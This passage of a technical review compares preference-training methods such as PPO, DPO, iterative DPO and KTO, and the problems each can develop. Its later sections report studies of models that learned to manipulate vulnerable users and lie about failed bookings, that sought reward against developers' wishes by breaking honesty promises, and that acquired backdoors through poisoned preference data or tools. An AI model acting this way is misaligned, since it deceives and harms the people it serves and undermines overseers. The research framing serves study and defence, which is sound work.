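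When a model uses search, good and bad answers can easily begin the same way. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect attempts opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so GRPO penalized good searches because of what came later. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the likelihood of a good or neutral response falls. With a large enough weight, the penalty prevented the collapse, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's average accuracy from 35% to 48%. They conclude that displacement drives the collapse. The results support that, though a penalty on changes to the policy might also stabilize training for other reasons.

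These papers show that displacement also occurs in GRPO, so it isn't unique to direct methods, but they don't show that it occurs across reinforcement learning as a whole. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work on search agents in which PPO stayed comparatively stable where GRPO collapsed.

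## Training on the model's own answers

Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO scores answers with an explicit reward model and trains on answers that the current policy has just written. Most comparisons of the two methods change both at once, but a developer can change either alone. Fisch and colleagues' distillation method uses an explicit reward model with a fixed set of answers. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh answers, which a person or a model has to label first.

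Fresh answers matter because the policy's answers change during training while a fixed dataset stays the same. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, here called A, B and C. The policy represents B as halfway between A and C, so raising B's logit above C's raises A's above B's by the same amount. Suppose all three start out equally likely and the data contain only a preference for B over C. Once B's logit is two points above C's, A has a probability of 87%, B 12% and C under 2%, although A appears nowhere in the data.

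In the case Song and colleagues have in mind, A is the best answer, so DPO has generalized well even though B became less likely. But the DPO loss would fall by exactly as much if A were a bad answer. Online training would by then be sampling A most of the time, so a labeler could mark it down.

### The same loss on fixed and fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of fresh answers. They relabelled four public preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model, which stood in for human judgment as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on those pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size trained on the pairs and then labelled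 the policy's fresh answers. They used the gold model to evaluate the results.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased in both settings, so a direct method can overoptimize on fresh answers too. But the online runs generally did better at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. This was true even though they had no additional human judgments and their labels came from an imperfect copy of the gold model. The offline runs were also tried with several learning rates and regularization strengths, while the online runs used one setting.

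One explanation Tang and colleagues tested was that online training covers more kinds of answer. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The timing evidently matters because a pair is most useful while the policy is still likely to write answers like those in it. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

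Offline training on better answers didn't close the gap either. It barely improved on the SFT model when the final online policy generated both answers in every pair and the gold model labelled them. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they were closer to what the policy generated at the start of training.

The offline policies wrote worse answers than the online policies despite ranking answers better. They ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly, so poor ranking doesn't explain the gap. All the policies became less likely to produce the dataset's preferred answers, but the drop was largest for the offline policies.

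With plain imitation of the better answer in each pair instead of IPO, online training still did better than offline training on most of the datasets, but training on shuffled online pairs now worked about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mostly for losses that also lower the probability of the worse answer. That would fit Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer causes the most unintended damage. The dispreferred answers in a fixed dataset become less likely as training goes on, whereas freshly sampled ones are answers the policy still gives.

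The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues caution that they used open datasets and did not test the strongest models of the time.

### What the preference data must cover

Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage from their data than RLHF does. They measure coverage by the ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model, which they assume wrote the answers in the dataset. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this ratio for every answer and every policy the model could express, a condition called global coverage. RLHF's guarantee requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

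Their counterexample, like the one from Xu and colleagues, has three answers, and the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose those two are equally likely and equally good, so the best policy leaves them at 50% each. Suppose also that the rewards DPO learns for them are each only 0.01 points too low. With β at 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and leaves 9.5% for the third answer. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model never gives that answer.

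For a real language model, the penalty would be finite but could be large. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, an error of 0.01 points in the rewards would lead to a KL divergence of about 22 and a penalty of about 2.2 points.

RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model's scores have a limit. If every score lies between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R points over the reference model. The KL penalty at the optimum can't exceed that gain, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β, or 20 when scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1. Developers commonly clip or normalize reward scores, which makes the assumption reasonable. Without a limit, RLHF could fail on the same example.

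In this theory, RLHF's advantage comes from combining bounded scores with a KL penalty on the policy's own answers. This protection is modest because, as Huang and colleagues point out, KL divergence grows slowly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can stay within the KL limit and still make some answers enormously more likely.

They then tested how much the KL penalty helps without any reward model. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss, samples fresh answers from the policy, and applies a KL penalty to those answers. Nobody has to label the fresh answers. The table shows results on Reddit summaries for two Pythia models, with GPT-4 as the judge:

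| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five epochs. Sampling from the policy therefore helps even when nobody judges the samples. But HyPO's win rates were below those reported for PPO in a similar set-up, so the KL penalty probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

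### When RLHF and DPO should give different results

The online advantage is puzzling because human judgments are the only evidence about quality in RLHF. A reward model fitted to them can lose some of that evidence, but neither it nor the policy's own samples can add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optima under ideal conditions, then compared offline and online DPO using the same starting SFT model, preference data, loss, settings and number of steps. For the online runs, the model wrote 25 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom answers became the new preference pair.

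Online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant with less preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that fresh answers merely make a good policy easier to find.

Another test used preference pairs whose answers were written by the SFT model. A round of online DPO starting from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO, as one would expect, because both trained on the same model's answers. But a further round on answers from the DPO policy still improved that policy. Swamy and colleagues attribute the online advantage to the fact that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, though Razin and colleagues partly dispute this explanation.

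The equivalence theorem holds only if the models are flexible enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* works out what happens with unlimited data when one or both models are too limited:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy model can express the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO may not catch up |
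| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well |
| No | No | Either can win |

If both models are too limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. This last result assumes that labels on fresh answers follow people's true preferences, which gives online DPO information that a reward model fitted once to old pairs doesn't have.

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model followed the same pattern. RLHF did better when the experimenters froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

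When data is scarce, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if neither model is too limited. Suppose an answer has 1,000 measurable features, but only 10 affect its reward. A reward model trained to rely on a few important features can have an error roughly proportional to 69 (10 × ln 1,000) divided by the number of pairs. DPO's error is proportional to 1,000 divided by that number, about 14 times as much. DPO's error is larger because the policy's next-token scores also reflect how the answer will continue, so they don't depend on just a few features. The proof shows that omitting the reward model can make the learning problem harder, but it covers only two-token answers, and its best bound needs an estimator that may be impractical to compute.

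### Iterative DPO and its labeler

Developers can give DPO fresh answers without switching to PPO. Iterative DPO repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score the answers, and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Make the trained policy the new reference model, and start again.

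*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the KL divergence becomes unstable if the policy keeps training on new answers against the original reference model. Resetting the reference each round is meant to prevent this, but it also loosens the limit on total drift. Suppose each round reaches DPO's optimum for the same reward r. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after three rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(3r/β), the same policy that one round with a third of the β would give. Three rounds at a β of 0.1 therefore allow as much drift from the SFT model as one round at 0.033. Real rounds usually stop well before the optimum, but the drift still accumulates.

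The second step needs a labeler. Collecting new human judgments every round is slow and expensive, so a common choice is an explicit reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Either one is a proxy that training can exploit, as in RLHF.

The selection step alone can magnify a labeler's bias. Suppose 5% of a policy's summaries are padded, and the labeler always prefers a padded summary to an unpadded one. If the policy writes 16 summaries for each prompt, at least one will be padded 56% of the time, so 56% of the preferred summaries will be padded, compared with 5% of all the summaries.

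*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) holds that DPO avoids reward overoptimization. In DPO, no reward model scores the unfamiliar answers that a policy finds by exploring, and the paper attributes DPO's own decline to overfitting the dataset. This distinction between the two causes is fair when the dataset is fixed, but it no longer applies once a reward model labels new answers for iterative DPO.

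In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the proxy preference model became less accurate on the policy's answers as the policy moved away from the original data. They suggest this partly explains why win rates fell. A larger policy reached a higher peak but still overoptimized. These runs used IPO, whose target limits the margin between answers. DPO has no such limit, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the same decline.

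Collecting new judgments each round should help more than only sampling new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it left less flexibility for optimization. The experiment used RLHF, but iterative DPO with a reward model as labeler has the same problem, because if nobody updates the labeler, its mistakes remain and each round gives the policy more chances to exploit them.

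### When the policy labels its own answers

A DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward, so it can be used to label its own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had already gone through DPO. In each round, the current policy generated 16 answers to every prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, calculated from the current policy and its predecessor, became a training pair. After two rounds of training on these pairs, the policy's benchmark scores had improved.

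These gains can't come from new information about what people want, because no one supplies any. In an idealized version, the procedure is equivalent to lowering β. Suppose the first round of DPO gives a policy proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Its implicit reward is r, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the next round's labels follow that reward through the Bradley–Terry formula and training reaches the optimum, the next policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(2r/β), which is what DPO would have given with half the β. This doubles the effect of every difference in reward, including differences that are mistakes. Real training can still gain from using the current model's answers, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest, but nothing in the loop corrects consistent errors in the implicit reward.

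The original preference data, for example, had almost no length bias. But when Chen and colleagues used the implicit reward to choose among the policy's own answers, the preferred ones were on average 1,031 characters longer than the dispreferred ones. They then subtracted a penalty for each character, set to nearly eliminate the average difference. This worked because they knew which bias to look for and could measure it without human help, but they had no comparable correction for errors they hadn't identified.

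They also mixed in pairs from the original dataset. An equal mixture worked best in their main comparison, which they attribute to the original pairs having better labels and the new pairs being closer to what the policy writes. When they ran a second round of ordinary DPO on the original pairs alone, one of the two models became much worse, though the other didn't.

It is unclear how well a policy can judge its own answers. Chen and colleagues took 500 pairs from their first round and had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. However, the pairs were the best and worst of 16 answers, selected partly by the implicit reward, so it scored the two answers in each pair very differently. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies could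 rank their own answers significantly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds. They warn that the process can collapse if the initial implicit reward is poor.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some developers now use both kinds of training in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's 7- and 32-billion-parameter language models, whose data and intermediate versions are all public. After pre-training, the main reasoning and chat models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The reasoning models improved at each stage.

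Ettinger and colleagues report that the DPO stage extended the model's reasoning abilities beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for reinforcement learning, as well as matching its style to what people like. In this pipeline, DPO comes before reinforcement learning and doesn't replace it.

That order could correct some of DPO's mistakes, because a checker gives no reward to wrong mathematical answers, including those DPO has made more likely. But checking the final answer can't detect flattery or needless length. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 also covered general chat, where quality is largely a matter of judgment. Any learned reward used there is a proxy that the policy could exploit.

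Habits from DPO can also survive the reinforcement learning that follows. For the chat models, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted answer lengths in the DPO data to encourage concise replies, and the models stayed concise through reinforcement learning. Unwanted habits could presumably persist in the same way if the later reward doesn't penalize them. A KL penalty that uses the DPO model as its reference would help preserve them.

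It is less clear whether a more cautious DPO stage makes later reward hacking less likely. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more cautious DPO, set by a higher β, led to more damage from reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then used reinforcement learning against three small reward models while tracking accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of total damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

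The experiment supports weak conclusions at best. It has only three runs, and the strength of the penalty during reinforcement learning also depended on β, so the two stages didn't vary independently. The damage measure divides accuracy by its starting value, which produces extreme values when that starting value is close to zero. In one run, the gap between measured reward and accuracy reached about minus three million. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied, but the policies' entropy after DPO was almost the same at all three settings.

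## Flattery, manipulation and poisoned labels

A better loss function or fresh answers can change what a policy learns from its feedback, but neither can correct the feedback. If labelers prefer an answer that agrees with them over one that is true, the true answer is labeled as rejected, and both PPO and direct methods train the policy to avoid it.

### When labelers prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and reward models often prefer sycophantic answers if they are well written.

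Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 60% of labelers prefer the answer that agrees with it to the one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the RLHF optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the agreeing answer rather than the correction by about 58. DPO has the same optimum under ideal conditions. Collecting more labels would estimate the 60% preference more precisely but would not remove it.

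Sycophancy can also spread through preference pairs in which nobody chose the flattering answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The SFT version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO version 32%. Reinforcement learning after DPO left the rate about the same.

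The preference data do not obviously favour answers that give way to the user. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in about 6% of the preferred answers and about 6% of the dispreferred ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, the label favoured that answer just 10.6% of the time.

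The sycophancy probably came from the pair of models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the dataset, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every dispreferred answer, so that the policy could learn from the difference in quality. But the larger model also gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on them with the labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%, far below the SFT version's.

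A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose model C writes every preferred answer and model R every dispreferred one, with probabilities p_C and p_R. Given two answers, the odds that C wrote the first and R the second are p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) to p_C(y₂)p_R(y₁). The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same odds if the reward is

r(x, y) = ln[p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)]

This reward is high for anything C writes more often than R does, including habits unrelated to quality. Blank and colleagues therefore compared the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates with the trained model's rate. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

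An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would have the same best fit, so RLHF should be at risk too, but the experiments covered only direct methods and SFT. KTO, ORPO, SimPO and three other direct methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast with the dispreferred answers causes much of DPO's increase.

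Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour, but the model remained just as sycophantic. Using more varied teachers worked better. In the other large part of the dataset, GPT-4.1 chose preferred and dispreferred answers from a pool of 23 models, and training on that part alone produced less than half of the full dataset's effect.

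Yang and colleagues argue that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy at all. They ran three benchmarks on successive versions of three open models. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the SFT version's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. The table shows the two models that used DPO:

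| What the benchmark measures | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a wrong rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Giving in to a wrong rebuttal | Tulu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinions | Tulu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
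| Protecting a user's self-image | Olmo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Protecting a user's self-image | Tulu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the rebuttal test, GPT-5.5 argued against the model's answer in four increasingly forceful ways, and the SFT version of Olmo 3 already gave in most of the time. Blank and colleagues used short challenges that the SFT version usually resisted, which left more room for the rate to rise. In both studies, Tulu 3 gave in slightly less often after DPO. But when Blank and colleagues retrained Tulu 3 on answers from the two Qwen3 models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

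DPO's contribution therefore seems to depend mostly on who wrote the answers. DPO also isn't always the worst stage, since Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose by about 2 points during DPO and by 12 during the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Manipulation without PPO

Flattery is a fairly mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could also teach a model to lie or to encourage dangerous habits. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and applied KTO in repeated rounds:

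1. The current policy talks with simulated users.
2. A language model playing the users rates the policy's messages.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples, and the lowest-rated sixteenth become bad ones.
4. KTO trains the policy on these examples for one epoch.

This procedure uses neither PPO nor a reward model fitted to preference pairs. Williams and colleagues still call it reinforcement learning, which is reasonable because the policy keeps generating new answers and learning from the ratings those answers receive.

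As in iterative DPO, training only on the extremes can make rare behaviour common. In the experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to give in to an urge such as gambling or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The model also learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful activity a user was considering, and to endorse extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

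At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy scenario with most users giving good ratings only to sound advice. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

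Ratings from the other 98% of users don't override those from this small group, because the policy can give different answers to different prompts. The user's background is part of the prompt, so the highest-rated answer for a vulnerable user depends only on how similar users respond. The same is true of the optimal policies for DPO and RLHF, since their rewards also depend on the prompt.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data to each round did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying, and the filter often missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training.

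The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call the advice scenario unrealistic. The experiment is better evidence about which training methods can lead to manipulation. They got similar results in early tests with a form of expert iteration, which applies SFT to the highest-rated conversations, although training was slower and less reliable. So a policy can learn to manipulate people without PPO, a trained reward model or even a penalty on bad answers.

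However, every run used fresh answers and new ratings in each round. A single pass over a fixed dataset can't reveal that a new lie earns approval. It could still teach manipulation if the preferred answers already contained it, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Some wrong labels are simple accidents, such as a labeler clicking the wrong button. DPO gives a mislabelled pair more weight when the policy already ranks it correctly, because the label makes that ranking look like an error. Two variants of DPO allow for such mistakes by assuming that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped. Write z for the implicit-reward gap between the labelled winner and loser. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

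conservative DPO loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(z) − ε ln σ(−z)

The slope of this loss is σ(z) − (1 − ε), so the loss reaches its minimum when σ(z) equals 1 − ε. That happens at

z = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

If ε is 10%, the target is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. A wider gap raises the loss, so training pushes the gap down. This removes DPO's pressure to widen the gap indefinitely, but the limit is loose. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2.2 makes the preferred answer about 3.5 billion times more likely relative to the other. IPO's target at the same β allows a factor of only 148.

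*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

robust DPO loss = [−(1 − ε) ln σ(z) + ε ln σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. But the average can mislead when each pair has only one label. With ε at 10%, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap z is σ(z) − 1.125, which is always negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

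For example, suppose one answer truly leads by one point, so that 73% of people prefer it, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. Each loss, with ε set correctly where it applies, has the following target:

| Loss | Target with very many labels | Target with one label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.78 | No limit |
| Conservative DPO | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 1.00 | No limit |

Robust DPO recovers the true gap if there are enough labels. Conservative DPO underestimates the gap even more than ordinary DPO does, but it is the only one of the three with a finite target when a pair has a single label, as most do. A language model can partly make up for the lack of labels by learning from similar pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* reports significantly higher win rates for robust DPO than for both DPO and conservative DPO, including with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and GPT-4 as the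 judge.

Neither variant fixes sycophancy, because both assume that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. If 60% of labelers choose the flattering answer, robust DPO with ε at 10% estimates that 62.5% would have chosen it if nobody had made a mistake. It therefore raises the target gap from 0.41 to 0.51, which makes the policy more sycophantic.

### Deliberately corrupted labels

Developers often hire outside labelers, and one of them could corrupt the data on purpose. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) measured how much corrupted data it takes to compromise DPO, using about 42,500 preference pairs and three 7-billion-parameter models. Most tests involved a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

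The attack required 4–5% of the data when the corrupted pairs were a random sample, but 0.5% (about 212 pairs) was enough when the attacker chose pairs for their influence on training. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a backdoor attack on PPO required at least 4%.

These figures don't show that PPO tolerates eight times as much poison. DPO and PPO look about equally vulnerable when the poisoned pairs are chosen at random. The earlier study also tested deliberately chosen pairs against PPO and found no benefit to the attacker, but it used a different selection rule. PPO may be harder to attack this way, or a better choice of pairs might have worked. Settling the question would require testing both methods on the same data with an equally determined attacker.

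The 0.5% figure also depends on long training. With Llama 2 7B, corrupting the selected 0.5% had little effect after two epochs. After five, GPT-4 rated the model's answers about as harmful as those of a model trained with 4% random corruption. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the model, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even with well-chosen pairs, the attacker needed to corrupt 25% of the data to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. A smaller β and more epochs each made backdoor attacks more effective. Limiting drift to avoid overoptimization therefore also gives some protection against poisoning.

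### Risks that depend on exploration

Exploration means trying new answers and learning from how they score. PPO explores, and so does the repeated KTO training described above, but DPO on a fixed dataset does not. Skipping exploration could remove some risks, but it does not fix flawed labels.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in which exploration causes most of the harm. The attack used poisoned SFT data to teach AI agents to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After SFT, it succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. But the tool gave correct answers, so agents earned more reward by consulting it than by working alone. Reinforcement learning, with no tampering in its data or reward, raised the success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and to 13–30% on held-out ones. DPO on a fixed dataset that never showed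 the tool would give agents no comparable incentive to use it more, although Zhang's result concerns only reinforcement learning.

A more general concern is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model looks the same as a well-aligned one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

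The models came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

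Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a forum post by vigji, repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not reproduce it. The two runs differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show what made o3 different.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Guessing what the grader wants can help on any task, whereas a trick for one kind of coding problem helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a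 trait more common. This framework could help test such explanations.

Traits can also spread without being useful in themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with success. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, GRPO made traits more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively, although the reward never depended on them directly.

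A trait can spread this way without exploration. The optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). As 1/β increases, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r under the current policy. The Olmo 3 results look like an example from direct training, since the teacher that wrote the better answers was also more sycophantic.

Reward-seeking probably depends more on exploration. To learn that guessing what the grader rewards raises its score, a policy has to act on a guess and be scored, which never happens in DPO on a fixed dataset. This is an inference from how the methods work, since Højmark and colleagues measured models trained with reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 test doesn't settle it either, because it looked for a change during reinforcement learning, and the model had presumably been through DPO before the first measurement.

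A direct method might still acquire reward-seeking from its data. If a reward-seeking model wrote the preferred answers and a less reward-seeking model wrote the rejected ones, the policy might pick up the trait as Olmo 3 picked up sycophancy, even if no single pair looked suspicious. Iterative DPO could teach reward-seeking more directly, because it samples fresh answers and has a grader score them. The KTO experiments show that such a loop can teach a model to exploit the people who rate it, but they don't show that the model would then seek reward in unrelated tasks.

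## PPO, DPO and ORPO compared on robustness and generalization

Experiments on one method can show how it fails, but not whether another method would have done better. Several studies have trained the same starting model with PPO and with direct methods, then tested the resulting models on the same prompts, but their rankings conflict. PPO wins some comparisons by more than 40 points and others by less than one, and it loses a few. Few of the studies include ORPO, and nearly all the evidence about its safety comes from one of them.

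### Safety training from a mismatched start

The widest gap in safety comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both answers in a pair were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred. Otherwise the safer one did. The starting model had learned from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its own answers differed from those in the pairs. Scoring models from the SafeRLHF project rated the results, with helpfulness measured relative to the project's own chatbot:

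| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
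| PPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

A better starting model and fewer preference pairs raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points with no change to its loss, while PPO needed neither adjustment. The benefit of dropping pairs fits the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers made models less safe. But only the pairs of two safe answers were labelled for helpfulness, so it isn't surprising that helpfulness collapsed without them.

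Iterative DPO used fresh answers and a learned reward model, as PPO does, and it became as safe as PPO. It was still much less helpful, so fresh answers and a reward model can't explain all of PPO's advantage. PPO also applies a KL penalty to its own answers and learns from the size of each reward, while DPO learns only from which answer won. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

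The scoring models were not used in training, but they come from the same project as the dataset used to train PPO's reward model. They may miss some of the same flaws as that reward model, which would inflate PPO's scores. PPO's lead was much smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

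### Code with exact labels

Programming problems come with tests that show whether a program works, so PPO can train on the true reward instead of a learned one. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Xu and colleagues had each 34-billion-parameter model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten that passed the public tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, the iterative DPO model 3.2% and the ordinary DPO model none. After one epoch of training, the DPO model often wrote meaningless code.

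DPO's labels were also correct, so misleading feedback did not cause its collapse. Its pairs came from the dataset rather than from the model, which is when Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect should be strongest. That effect is a plausible explanation, although a poorly chosen β or learning rate could also produce gibberish. PPO didn't use a flawed reward model, so the result doesn't show how it would have performed with one.

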